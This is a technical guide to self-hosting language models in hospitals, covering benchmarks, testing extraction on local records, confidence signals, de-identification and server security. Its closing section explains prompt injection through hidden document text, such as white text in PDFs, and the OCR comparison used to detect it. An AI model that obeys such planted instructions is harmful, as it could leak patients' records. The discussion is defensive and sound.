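*EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on conversations about 967 American patients. Each patient had one to five discharge summaries, and the model received all of them at the start, so it didn't have to search. It then answered a series of multiple-choice questions with five options each. After every question about the patient's care, a second one asked which sections of which summaries contained the answer.

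| Model | Type | Answer right | Answer and source right | Every answer in the conversation right | Every answer right and sourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 98.3% | 87.4% | 87.5% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Hosted | 97.9% | 91.7% | 84.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Open-weight | 95.9% | 76.5% | 73.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout 109B | Open-weight | 92.8% | 73.7% | 59.5% | 13.8% |
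| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 89.9% | 68.7% | 50.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | Open-weight | 92.8% | 66.9% | 57.6% | 6.0% |

The best open-weight model is only two points behind the best hosted model when graded on answers alone, but 15 points behind when the source must also be correct. Medical training didn't help, as MedGemma 27B scored slightly below the general Gemma 3 27B on both measures.

The right option in each source question is the smallest set of sections that fully supports the answer, and some of the wrong options contain that set plus a section that isn't needed. A model that chooses one of those gets the question wrong, although a doctor who followed its reference would still find the evidence, so the percentages understate how useful the sources would be in practice. The same rule applies to every model, so its strictness alone doesn't explain why the open-weight models trail.

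An organization can take some of this work away from the model by using the same evidence check as in extraction. When the software finds the quoted sentence in the notes, it can also identify the note and section. A person still has to judge whether the sentence supports the answer.

#### How small error rates add up

A few points of accuracy matter more in a conversation than in a single answer. If a model gets each answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n answers in a row right with probability pⁿ. The test has 8,036 questions about care for 967 patients, an average of 8.3 per conversation. The table compares pⁿ with the measured results.

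| Model and requirement | Right per answer | Predicted for the whole conversation | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answer only | 98.3% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, answer only | 95.9% | 70% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, answer and source | 91.7% | 49% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, answer and source | 76.5% | 11% | 17% |

A 2.4-point difference per answer becomes a 13- or 14-point difference per conversation. To get every answer right in 90% of such conversations, a model would need to answer about 98.7% of questions correctly.

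The measured figures are mostly a little higher than the predictions because errors cluster in fewer conversations, which leaves more conversations with no errors. Averaged over all 24 models, accuracy was 83.3% after a correct answer and 74.9% after a wrong one. Kim and colleagues designed some wrong options to follow on from earlier mistakes, and some patients' records are harder than others.

As a simple precaution, the software can therefore send each question with the record but without the model's earlier answers, so that a mistake in one answer can't affect later ones. Follow-up questions such as "and what dose?" would then need rewriting to make sense on their own.

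### Why the two tests show different gaps

In BRIE, the open-weight models matched GPT-5.4 and were about four points behind Opus. In EHRNote-ChatQA, they were far behind on sourced answers. Part of this difference comes from the models' ages. BRIE included Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.6, released in February and April 2026. The open-weight models in EHRNote-ChatQA date mostly from 2025, while GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, which adds several months to the usual lag between open-weight and hosted models.

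The tests also measure different things. The main difficulty in BRIE is finding scattered facts in a huge record and deciding which to include. All the models struggled with that, and the reference answers were open to debate, which makes the differences between models harder to see. BRIE's recall score doesn't check whether a model can name the right note. EHRNote-ChatQA uses short records, and the strongest models get nearly every answer right. Most of the difference between models comes from how well they match an answer to its exact sections.

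Park and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from 2025, picked out relevant sections of a chart about as well as the hosted models did. Of its top five choices, 80% were relevant, compared with 81% to 83% for the hosted models. It scored 0.29 at combining the evidence into a list of diagnoses, while GPT 5.3 scored 0.70. The open-weight Kimi 2.5 scored highest, at 0.73, but the researchers had also used it to write the records, which may have helped it.

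Modest hardware may be enough for short texts. In *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026) entered a competition on answering questions about health records, using systems that ran entirely on a notebook computer. They scored above average in two of the four tasks.

A hospital probably loses little by using a current open-weight model to find information in long records if a clinician opens the notes the model cites. If no clinician will do that and every statement needs a precise source, the evidence favors a hosted model, though nobody has yet published a test of this on the open-weight models of late 2026.

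### Questions over database tables

Some of a person's records are in database tables, such as laboratory results, prescriptions and payments. Searching passages is a poor way to find the lowest of 300 hemoglobin values. Instead, the model can translate the question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the database does the calculation:

```sql
SELECT MIN(value)
FROM lab_results
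WHERE patient_id = 4711
  AND test = 'hemoglobin'
  AND taken_on >= '2026-01-01';
```

*How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured how well self-hosted models turn questions into database queries on BIRD, a public set of 1,534 questions about 11 databases on general subjects. Each model received the table and column names, the question and a hint about what the terms mean. Its query counted as right only if it returned the same rows as the reference query. Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models from 2024, got 42.6% right with 7 billion parameters, 52.0% with 14 billion and 54.9% with 32 billion.

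When a query failed to run, the software could send the error message back to the model and ask for a correction. This raised the 32B model to 56.2%. Of its 672 remaining errors, 640 were queries that ran but returned the wrong result, so there was no error message to send back. Two other techniques didn't help. Removing tables that seemed irrelevant from the prompt sometimes made the results worse, and taking a majority vote among five attempts used five times as many tokens.

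These figures are probably too low for a current model, because BIRD's reference queries contain errors, the prompt left out data types and sample values, and newer models write better code. According to its developers, a 32B model trained specifically for SQL reached 70.5%, which still means about three wrong answers in ten.

The hemoglobin query can run without an error and still return the wrong answer. Laboratories rename tests over the years, and Moll and colleagues found that 31% of the laboratory tests in their Munich records had two or more names. If the laboratory stored some results under "Hb", the query would miss them, and the lowest value might be among them. Someone has to map the names to a single list before any model writes queries, as the Munich team did.

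For questions that staff ask often, it is safer for a programmer to write and check the queries once, so that the model only picks one and fills in the patient number and dates. Letting the model write its own SQL suits analysts who can read the query before they trust the result.

The account that runs the queries should have read-only access. In the first version of Beskorovainyi's study, the test software could also write to the databases. Some models produced commands that altered the tables, and later runs used the altered versions, so he had to correct the results.

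An organization that can't send records out could also have a stronger hosted model write the SQL, then run the query on its own database. The prompt in this study contained no rows from the tables, so the hosted model would need only the question and the table and column names. The software would have to replace patients' names and numbers in the question with placeholders and keep the results and error messages inside the organization.

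## Test on your own records and set rules for doubtful cases

Published scores come from other organizations' records, so a hospital has to measure a model on its own reports before it relies on the output. If two people each review the same 300 reports at five minutes a report, the test takes each of them about 25 hours. The results also help the hospital decide which outputs a person needs to check.

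### Draw a sample and settle the right answers

For the registry, the procedure could be:

1. Draw 300 reports at random from the 100,000, at most one per patient, because reports on the same patient tend to share the same difficulties.
2. Pick another 100 rare or awkward reports, such as those with two tumors, bad scans or unusual organs, and score them separately so that they don't distort the overall error rate.
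3. Have two people fill in the fields independently, from the same written definitions and without seeing the model's answers.
4. Measure how often they agree on each field. A third person then settles the differences, and the settled answers become the reference.
5. Run the model and compare its output with the reference.

The hospital should use other reports to improve its prompt. If it rewrites the prompt after seeing the errors in these 300, the final score will be too high.

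A plain percentage can exaggerate agreement when one answer dominates. Suppose two people each marked 5% of reports at random as showing lymphatic invasion. They would still agree on 90.5% of reports (0.95² + 0.05²). Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) had two experienced coders sort 150 invented interviews with refugees by the speaker's main unmet need. The coders differed on 8 interviews, or 5.3%. By chance they would have differed on about 86%, so alpha was 1 − 0.053 ÷ 0.86 = 0.94. If alpha is low for a registry field, the hospital should rewrite the field's definition before it tests a model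 on it.

#### Why a score above human agreement means little

On English soft-tissue tumor reports, the best model tested by Spaanderman and colleagues scored 0.76, while the human annotators agreed with each other at 0.73. This doesn't mean the model was better than the annotators, because its answers were compared with the settled reference and theirs were compared with each other's.

Suppose two annotators each get 90% of yes/no questions right, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A model that gets 85% right would score higher than their 82% agreement and still be worse than either annotator. Spaanderman and colleagues also picked their top model from 90 combinations of model and prompting method on the same reports, which can raise the top score.

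Scoring each annotator against the same reference as the model makes the comparison fairer. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* for a model that finds identifying text in Dutch hospital notes. The model found 98.9% of the identifying text, and the two annotators found 98.8% and 98.5%. The comparison still favors the annotators somewhat, because they helped create the reference.

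### How much 300 reports can show

The margin of error on a measured accuracy is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of records)

For 95% accuracy on 300 records, the margin of error is 2.5 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 92.5% and 97.5%. Across the whole registry, the model would then get between 2,500 and 7,500 values wrong in that field. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 1,800 reports. The margin also depends on how many reports contain the field. If only 100 of the 300 give a T stage, it grows to 4.3 points.

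The formula fails when the model makes no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. A model with a true error rate of 1% would make no mistakes on 300 records about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so an error-free test is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 1,000 wrong values in the registry. The rule of three estimates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of records.

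To compare two models, the hospital should run both on the same reports and look only at those that just one model gets right. Suppose one model scores 95% and the other 93%, and only the first is right on 15 reports while only the second is right on 9. That difference could easily be chance, so the cheaper or faster model would be a reasonable choice.

### Sort the errors and set a threshold

When the model leaves a field blank although the report gives a value (an omission), a better field description often helps. When it fills in a value where the report gives none (an invention), the remedy is often a schema that allows null. When it enters a value that the report does not support for that field (a wrong choice), such as the size of the polyp instead of the tumor, it often needs an extra rule or example.

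Yu, Martin and colleagues (2026) sorted errors in much this way in *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs*. They trained a 1B model to extract 52 values from heart MRI reports offline. It made 40 errors in 220 test reports: 15 omissions, 20 values from the wrong field and 5 slightly inexact numbers. The model got 99.65% of values right, but it made an error in about one report in ten.

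To decide whether a model is good enough, the hospital can estimate the time lost to each kind of error and compare the total with the time manual entry takes. In an invented example, suppose entering a T stage by hand takes 2 minutes, looking up a blank takes 3, and a wrong stage causes 40 minutes of trouble later. Suppose also that people get 2% of stages wrong. Manual entry then takes 2 + 0.02 × 40 = 2.8 minutes per report on average.

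| Error | Share of reports | Minutes per error | Minutes per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 4% | 3 | 0.12 |
| Wrong choice | 2% | 40 | 0.80 |
| Invention | 1% | 40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 7% | | 1.32 |

With 4% omissions, the model beats manual entry as long as fewer than (2.8 − 0.12) ÷ 40 = 6.7% of its values are wrong choices or inventions. The upper end of the margin of error should also be below 6.7%. Nine wrong values in 300 would pass because the true rate is probably below 5%, but fifteen would fail because the true rate could be 7.5%.

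The costs depend on the task. For a doctor's questions about allergies, omissions should cost the most.

### The humanitarian interview test

Marston and colleagues show how such a threshold works in practice. In April 2026 they tested 46 model configurations on the 150 invented interviews. The models sorted each interview into one of nine categories, such as food, education or physical safety. Each model coded every interview seven times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer.

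A model had to pass two tests. It passed the first if its alpha against the human reference was at least 0.80, and the second if fewer than 1% of its answers named a need that the interview didn't mention. Naming a real but secondary need was a milder error. Of the 46 configurations, 32 passed the first test. The team kept the best configuration of each underlying model, which left 14. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b and six hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also passed the second test.

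The second test's 1% limit is too strict to check reliably with 150 interviews. Seven runs on 150 interviews make 1,050 answers, so gpt-oss-120b's rate of 0.6% is about six answers. Gemma 4 31B failed with 1.2%, or about 13. Models in the reliable group gave the same answer in all seven runs, so a single interview could account for the difference of about seven answers. To enforce a 1% limit, a hospital needs at least 300 records, and more if it expects any errors.

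The averages also hid poor results in some categories. Thirteen of the 14 models had trouble with physical safety, which people often mention only indirectly. When speakers described discrimination, gpt-oss-120b tended to record the service they had been denied instead. No model was consistently good at choosing "other" for needs outside the list, so a registry with an "other" option should test it specifically.

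Reasoning before answering raised Gemma 4 31B's alpha from 0.73 to 0.87. For fields that need judgment, it is worth testing a model with reasoning both on and off.

The interviews were all in English, and KoboToolbox, which ran the study, builds software for this kind of coding. The results are a good reason to shortlist gpt-oss-120b, but they can't replace a test on real records.

### Check subgroups and repeated runs

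A model can score well overall and still do badly on one group of records, so the hospital should break down its results by laboratory, language, report length, organ, and whether the report was a scan. The model that Hellemans and colleagues trained on hospital notes found 98.9% of identifying text in hospital notes but only 87.0% in notes from a general practice.

An error rate measured on a small group of reports is imprecise. Two errors in 30 reports could mean a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%. If a group matters, such as reports in a minority language, the sample needs about 100 more reports from it.

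The hospital should also run the test several times with the exact model file, quantization and serving software it will use. Marston and colleagues found that Mistral Large 3 gave two or three different answers for a third of the interviews. The hospital can then repeat the test on the same 300 reports after every update to the software or the model.

### Get a hosted baseline without sending records

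Without a hosted model for comparison, the hospital can't tell whether a poor score comes from the model or from the task. It can test the hosted model on invented records. Marston and colleagues specified each interview's main need, competing needs, speaking style and length, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text. Researchers with field experience compared the results with real interviews and revised the process nine times. The hospital could do the same with pathology reports, as long as nobody pastes a real report into the prompt as an example. It would be better to write the reports with a model that isn't being tested, which Marston and colleagues did not do.

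Scores on invented text can be higher or lower than scores on real records. In the Dutch study, Qwen3-8B found 91% of identifying text in invented notes, 84% in real hospital notes and 61% in general-practice notes. An older Dutch tool did worse on the invented notes (77%) than on the real hospital notes (86%). The hospital should therefore run its local model on both the invented and the real reports. If the scores and the kinds of error are similar, the hosted model's lead on the invented reports is probably a fair guide to its lead on real ones.

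### Which signals of doubt to trust

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) groups methods for estimating a model's confidence into three families: token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and the model's own statement of how sure it is. A fourth signal suits extraction: whether the value or a supporting quotation appears in the document.

Researchers often grade a confidence signal by its AUC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared several signals on invoice fields that GPT-4o had extracted, about a quarter of which were wrong.

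| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.69 |
| Average token probability | 0.71 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.74 |
| Classifier trained on token probabilities | 0.88 |
| Classifier trained on checks against the page text | 0.90 |
| Classifier trained on all signals, including a second reading | 0.93 |

For the second reading, the model listed whatever values it saw on the page instead of filling in one requested field at a time. The two prompts tend to lead to different errors, so a disagreement between them is more informative than a disagreement between two runs of one prompt. The classifiers needed about 1,100 labeled fields. The test set had only 267, so the small differences at the bottom of the table are uncertain.

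#### Token probabilities

A self-hosted model can output the probability of every token it writes. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) used these probabilities to measure uncertainty in Llama 3.3 70B, which they ran inside their hospital to extract how narrow each heart artery was. Their measure was the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens at the point where the model was least certain. Of the 1,077 values, 110 were wrong.

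The gap was the best of ten token-probability and self-reported measures, but its AUC was only 0.58 on its own. Checking the less certain half of the values would have found 69 of the 110 errors (63%), compared with 50% by checking a random half, and missed the 41 errors where the model was more confident. The gap also can't detect a mistake in the scan report itself. When a later, more reliable examination contradicted the report, the model had usually copied the report correctly.

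#### Agreement between runs

A model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand it the same way every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right*, analyzed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Smaller GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Extraction is much easier, so consistent errors should be rarer, but a model that takes "tumor size" to mean the size of the removed tissue will do so in every run.

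Agreement between runs works better alongside other checks. Yu and colleagues averaged three scores: whether three runs agreed, whether the value was in a plausible range, and whether it fitted the other values in the report. For example, the share of blood the heart pumps out per beat has to match the heart's volumes. They checked 100 values with an average score below 0.7 and 100 above it, and found 42% and 1% wrong, respectively. With only 100 values checked in the higher group, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

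#### Supporting quotations

A missing quotation is a clear reason to check a value, but a value can be wrong even when its quotation is real. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated separately whether a value was right and whether the marked place on the page supported it.

They used a small open-weight model and could read its internal calculations, which hosted services don't reveal. Using these calculations raised the AUC for the value from 0.73 to 0.91 on familiar document types, but much of the advantage disappeared on new ones. Labeling about 120 fields from each new type raised the AUC for the evidence from 0.64 to 0.91 on one collection and from 0.68 to 0.83 on another. A hospital should likewise recheck its cutoffs whenever reports start arriving from a new laboratory.

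### Send doubtful cases to a person

A value is worth reviewing when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the time an error would waste, is more than the time the review takes. If a review takes 2 minutes and a wrong stage wastes 40 minutes, any group of values with an error rate above 5% is worth reviewing.

This rule also shows whether a signal is useful. On the heart-scan reports, the error rate was about 13% in the less certain half and 8% in the more certain half. A reviewer would have to check both halves, so the signal would save no work. With the combined score that Yu and colleagues used, the hospital could review only the values below 0.7.

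For the registry, a person could review:

- any output that fails a software check twice, or whose quotation is not in the report
- any value on which two differently built prompts disagree
- any value with a low confidence score, if the test showed that the score separates right from wrong
- every report in a group where the model did badly in the test
- a random 1% of everything else, to measure the errors that the other rules miss

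Stricter cutoffs quickly increase the number of reports people have to check. In *RadAnnotate* (2026), a system could label 90% of radiology reports automatically with a match score of 0.86 to 0.87, but only 54% to 63% with a score of 0.91 or 0.92. At those lower rates, people would have to check 37,000 to 46,000 of the registry's reports, which would take 1,200 to 1,500 hours at 2 minutes each.

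### Remove identifiers and ask a hosted model

The alternative is to strip out names, dates and other identifiers on the hospital's own machines and send the rest to a stronger hosted model. This helps only if the local model is causing the errors. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), about 60% of the disagreements with expert reviewers were between neighboring severity categories, such as moderate and major. If the record is unclear in such cases, a person should decide. A hosted model makes more sense for tasks such as working out implied follow-up steps, where the open-weight models were clearly worse.

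#### How many letters come out clean

Suppose a tool finds 99% of identifiers and each letter contains 30. If the misses are independent, the chance that it finds all 30 in a letter is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. Out of 1,000 letters, about 260 would leave the hospital with at least one identifier still in them. To remove every identifier from 97% of letters, the tool would have to find 99.9% of identifiers.

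Sending less text helps just as much. The tool that catches 99% of identifiers will catch all three in an excerpt that contains three 97% of the time. It will catch all 90 in a set of three full letters about one patient only 40% of the time.

#### What current tools find

*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compares tools on two collections of American hospital notes with realistic fake identifiers. Burkin's tool, DeidSharp, combines fixed rules with Gemma 4 26B, which runs on one 16 GB graphics card. To find more identifiers, one version adds a model trained on clinical notes. Each cell gives the share of identifiers found, then the precision.

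| Tool | Nursing notes | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp, tuned to find more | 98.9%, 54% | 95.3%, 96% |
| DeidSharp, tuned for precision | 96.5%, 83% | 94.0%, 99% |
| deid (rules and word lists) | 97.3%, 73% | 92.1%, 96% |
| Stanford/Penn (trained model) | 96.1%, 64% | 73.8%, 98% |
| Philter (rules) | 91.5%, 7% | 99.4%, 72% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter (trained model) | 32.9%, 59% | 28.8%, 96% |

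An identifier counted as found if the tool marked any part of it, so some found identifiers may still have been partly readable. The nursing notes are short, and the best version missed 10 identifiers in 1,307 notes. The discharge summaries contained about 59 identifiers each, and the same version missed an average of nearly three per summary. Burkin filled the gaps in those summaries with invented names, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

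General language models are not reliable enough to do this job without testing. The small models in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* scored far below a model the hospital had trained for the task. Burkin also found that when Gemma reviewed the identifiers it had listed, it threw out about a quarter of the real ones.

A small trained model can be faster and more accurate. The Dutch model from Hellemans and colleagues processed 300 notes in 18 seconds on a graphics card, or in about five minutes without one. Qwen3-8B took more than three hours on the same card and found less. The team also released a version trained only on invented notes, which a Dutch-speaking hospital could use as a starting point.

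Removing identifiers can also remove medical information. The Dutch system shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which preserves the time between an operation and a relapse. It also keeps ages more exact for infants than for adults, because a difference of a few months matters more medically in infants.

#### Whether someone could still identify the patient

The most reassuring evidence comes from the University of California, San Francisco, which ran Philter on more than 130 million notes from 2.75 million patients before making them available to researchers. According to Hellemans and colleagues, an outside audit found no remaining identifiers in any of the 17 categories other than dates, and estimated that shifted dates left fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk, which is still up to about 690 people. However, this version of Philter was adapted to one hospital, and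 the default version missed more than 8% of identifiers in Burkin's nursing notes.

The human reference annotations can also miss identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that both the removal tools and the reference annotations had missed, so a measured score of 99% may be too high.

Even a letter without names can identify someone. A 34-year-old firefighter who has a rare sarcoma and had an operation in a small town may be easy to recognize. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) describes attacks that used reasoning models to recover masked details from two public text collections. Such attacks will probably improve as models do, and an organization can't take back text it has already sent out.

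For the few cases that go to a hosted model, the hospital can therefore take these precautions:

1. Send only the passage that the question needs.
2. Replace identifiers with invented ones of the same kind instead of black bars, so that a real name the tool missed is harder to spot among the fakes.
3. Have a person read each passage before it leaves, looking for unusual jobs, places and events as well as names.
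4. Use a provider whose contract and retention terms would be acceptable for identifiable records, because some identifiers will get through.

If the diagnosis or the patient's story is distinctive, removing names won't protect the patient, so the case should go to a human reviewer.

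## Secure and maintain the server

An organization that self-hosts has to patch its servers, watch for intruders and guard the logs itself, work that a hosted provider's staff would otherwise do. Most of the risk is in the ordinary software around the model, because the model itself doesn't store the records it processes and can't open a network connection.

### Where personal data collects

One pathology report can leave copies in many places.

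| Place | What it can hold | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads and temporary files | The whole report | Delete them after extraction, even if the job crashes |
| The server's memory | Recent prompts and answers | Run the model under its own user account and restart it regularly |
| Logs | Filenames, error messages, sometimes whole prompts | Record only what someone needs, and set an expiry date |
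| Saved conversations and caches | Text that users have already sent | Turn saving off, or separate it by user |
| Search index | Passages of notes and the number lists that represent them | Apply the same access rules as for the record |
| Results | Extracted fields, often in spreadsheets on staff computers | Load them straight into the registry |
| Backups | Any of the above | Leave out temporary files, and set an expiry date |
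| Fine-tuned weights | Fragments of the training records | Guard them like patient records |

Deleting the passages from a search index and keeping only their number lists doesn't make the index anonymous, because a model can be trained to turn the lists back into text. In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained one that recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word.

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested for leftover prompt text by putting a random code in each prompt and then searching the computer for it. After one request, the server's memory still held 13 or 14 copies of the code. After twelve users had taken turns, it still held text from eleven of them. A patch that wiped some of the memory after each request removed 69% of the leftover text, but some text from the same eleven users could still be recovered. Once the server program had stopped,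 they found nothing in the memory areas they checked, so a nightly restart helps. A program can read the memory only if it runs under the same user account as the model, so the model should have its own account.

Files on disk last longer. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, wrote prompts to a plain-text log by default, and the codes were still in it days later. Turning off one setting stopped the logging. Ollama, a popular free alternative, left no prompts in the files the researchers searched. It also opened no outside connections in 205 monitored sessions, which supports the privacy case for local models. These tests covered consumer software running small models, so a hospital that uses other software should repeat the search with its own planted codes.

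### CIDER's data handling

CIDER, the Hungarian extraction system, is a good example in several ways. According to Posta and colleagues, it keeps uploaded reports in temporary storage and deletes them after extraction. Its logs contain times, session numbers, filenames, token counts and errors, but no report text or extracted values. It sends no usage data (telemetry) to outside companies.

Filenames can still identify people. CIDER can group files that share a patient-specific prefix, so a filename may contain a patient number. The log would then show that this person had a tumor report on a certain day. A hospital can avoid this by giving files random names before upload and storing the list that links names to patients elsewhere. It should also check the error messages, because some programs quote the text that caused the error.

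The paper describes CIDER's environment as "air-gapped", which means that it has no connection to outside networks. It also mentions a publicly accessible web address where users work with the system. A server that anyone on the internet can reach isn't air-gapped in the strict sense. The public page may run on a separate machine, or it may be a demonstration copy. A reviewer should ask:

- Does the public page pass files to the machine that processes the hospital's own records?
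- Who can log in, and how does the system check their identity?
- Which outside addresses can the model server contact, and what blocks the others?
- What happens to temporary files if a job crashes, or if a backup runs in the middle of one?
- How long do logs and exported spreadsheets last, and who can read them?
- How do software updates reach a machine that has no outside connection?

### Servers left open to the internet

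Many people who run their own model leave it open to anyone on the internet. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) counted such servers with a search engine for internet-connected machines. *Ollama Drama* (2025), by the internet-scanning company Censys, is a one-day count that leaves out likely decoys set up by researchers to study attackers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counts every address seen over 293 days. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports a scan by the security company Rapid7.

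| Date | Source | Method | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hou and colleagues | Search engine index | 155,423 |
| September 2025 | Censys | One day, without likely decoys | About 10,600 |
| 2025 | SentinelLABS | Total over 293 days | 175,108 |
| July 2026 | Ibrahim and colleagues | One day | 32,723 |
| November 2026 | KIberblick | Rapid7 scan | 7,675 |

The methods differ too much for the table to show a trend. More than a third of the addresses in the SentinelLABS total appeared only once. Censys's own count of addresses with any of 44 AI products is a better guide. It rose from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). Other serving software is less common on the open internet. Hou and colleagues found 6,077 servers running vLLM, which CIDER uses, and 4,234 running llama.cpp,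 an engine for quantized models on ordinary computers.

Most of these servers are probably open by accident. *InferD* (2026) explains that serving software often assumes a trusted network and leaves it to the operator to provide one. Ollama, for example, requires no password and by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. If someone changes one setting so that a colleague can use it from another desk, it accepts connections from any address, and the hospital's firewall may be all that separates it from the internet. Running Ollama in Docker, a common tool for packaging server software, can also expose it. The example command in Ollama's documentation opens the port to other machines, and blocking the port in ufw, a standard Linux firewall, doesn't help because Docker's traffic bypasses ufw.

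Strangers find an open server quickly. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026), 14 decoy servers received their first malicious request within five hours. In *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses over 84 days. Most came from automated programs listing the available models, but some were attempts to read files, run the visitor's own software or mine cryptocurrency. Rapid7 found signs of outsiders in 54.8% of the model lists it checked on real servers. On 55 servers, the lists contained paths to sensitive files such as password stores, although that doesn't prove anyone read them.

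The organization can prevent nearly all of this with a few measures:

- Let the model answer only the machine it runs on, or put a login and an encrypted connection in front of it.
- Block outgoing connections except to addresses that the server needs.
- Test from outside, for example through a phone's mobile connection, whether the server responds.
- Turn off Ollama's cloud models.

Even on a well-protected server, choosing a model whose name ends in ":cloud" sends the records to Ollama's computers, where the model runs. Rapid7 found at least one such model on 79% of the open servers. Setting OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1 disables these models.

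If an unfamiliar model appears in the list, staff should first check whether a colleague installed it. If nobody did, KIberblick recommends disconnecting the server, saving the logs and disk before deleting anything, replacing every password and key stored on the machine, and rebuilding it from scratch. Staff have to tell the data protection officer at once, because the GDPR generally gives 72 hours to report a breach.

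### Flaws in the serving software

Security researchers keep finding serious flaws in the programs that run models.

| Software | Flaw | What an attacker could do | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | CVE-2026-7482 | Read parts of the server's memory without a password | February 2026 |
| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-137567 | Run programs on the server through an optional component that spreads a model over several machines | November 2026 |
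| vLLM | CVE-2025-32444 | Run programs on the server through an optional component that shares the attention cache between machines | April 2025 |

The Ollama flaw matters most for privacy, because the exposed memory may contain other users' conversations. *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (ThaiCERT, 2026), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, repeated an estimate of servers at risk that is about nine times the July count by Ibrahim and colleagues. The real number was probably lower. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the fix came out on February 25 and that researchers published the flaw on May 5, so anyone who installed updates once a month had the fix before the flaw became public.

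The llama.cpp flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, notes that the affected component is optional. A hospital with one server needs neither that component nor the vLLM one, so leaving optional parts off is an easy protection. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports ten more llama.cpp flaws that researchers presented at a security conference in August.

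Some flaws matter even if no outsider can reach the server. Ibrahim and colleagues gave two users separate passwords for one llama.cpp server and turned on the option to save conversations. The second user could load the first one's saved conversation in all 200 attempts, because the server checked that the password was valid but not whose conversation it was. When asked to continue, the model repeated the first user's secret 126 times. Departments that shouldn't see each other's patient data need separate server programs, or a layer in front that checks each request.

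That layer can have flaws too. According to Censys (2026), attackers are already exploiting one in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to several models. A gateway often stores the access keys for every service behind it, so one break-in exposes all of them.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A model receives its instructions and the document as one sequence of tokens, with no reliable barrier between them. If the document contains a sentence addressed to the model, the model may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The sentence can be invisible to a person, for instance white text on a white page, and still reach the model, because programs that extract text from PDFs usually ignore color. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes prompt injection in its 2026 list of the most critical risks for language models.

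A pathologist has little reason to plant such a sentence. The risk is higher when the document's author stands to gain from the result, as with benefit applications, insurance claims and student transcripts. Comparing the extracted text with an OCR reading of the page image helps, because OCR reads only text visible on the page. Checking that the model's quotation appears in the document doesn't help, because the planted sentence is in the document too.

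How much harm the sentence can do depends on what the model can do. In the registry job, the model gets one report per request, has no tools and can only fill in fields that the schema allows, so the worst outcome is a wrong entry for that report. An agent that can search every patient's notes and send email could email out other patients' records. SentinelLABS rates tools on a server without a proper login as the most severe risk in its survey, and found that more than 48% of the open servers offered tools.

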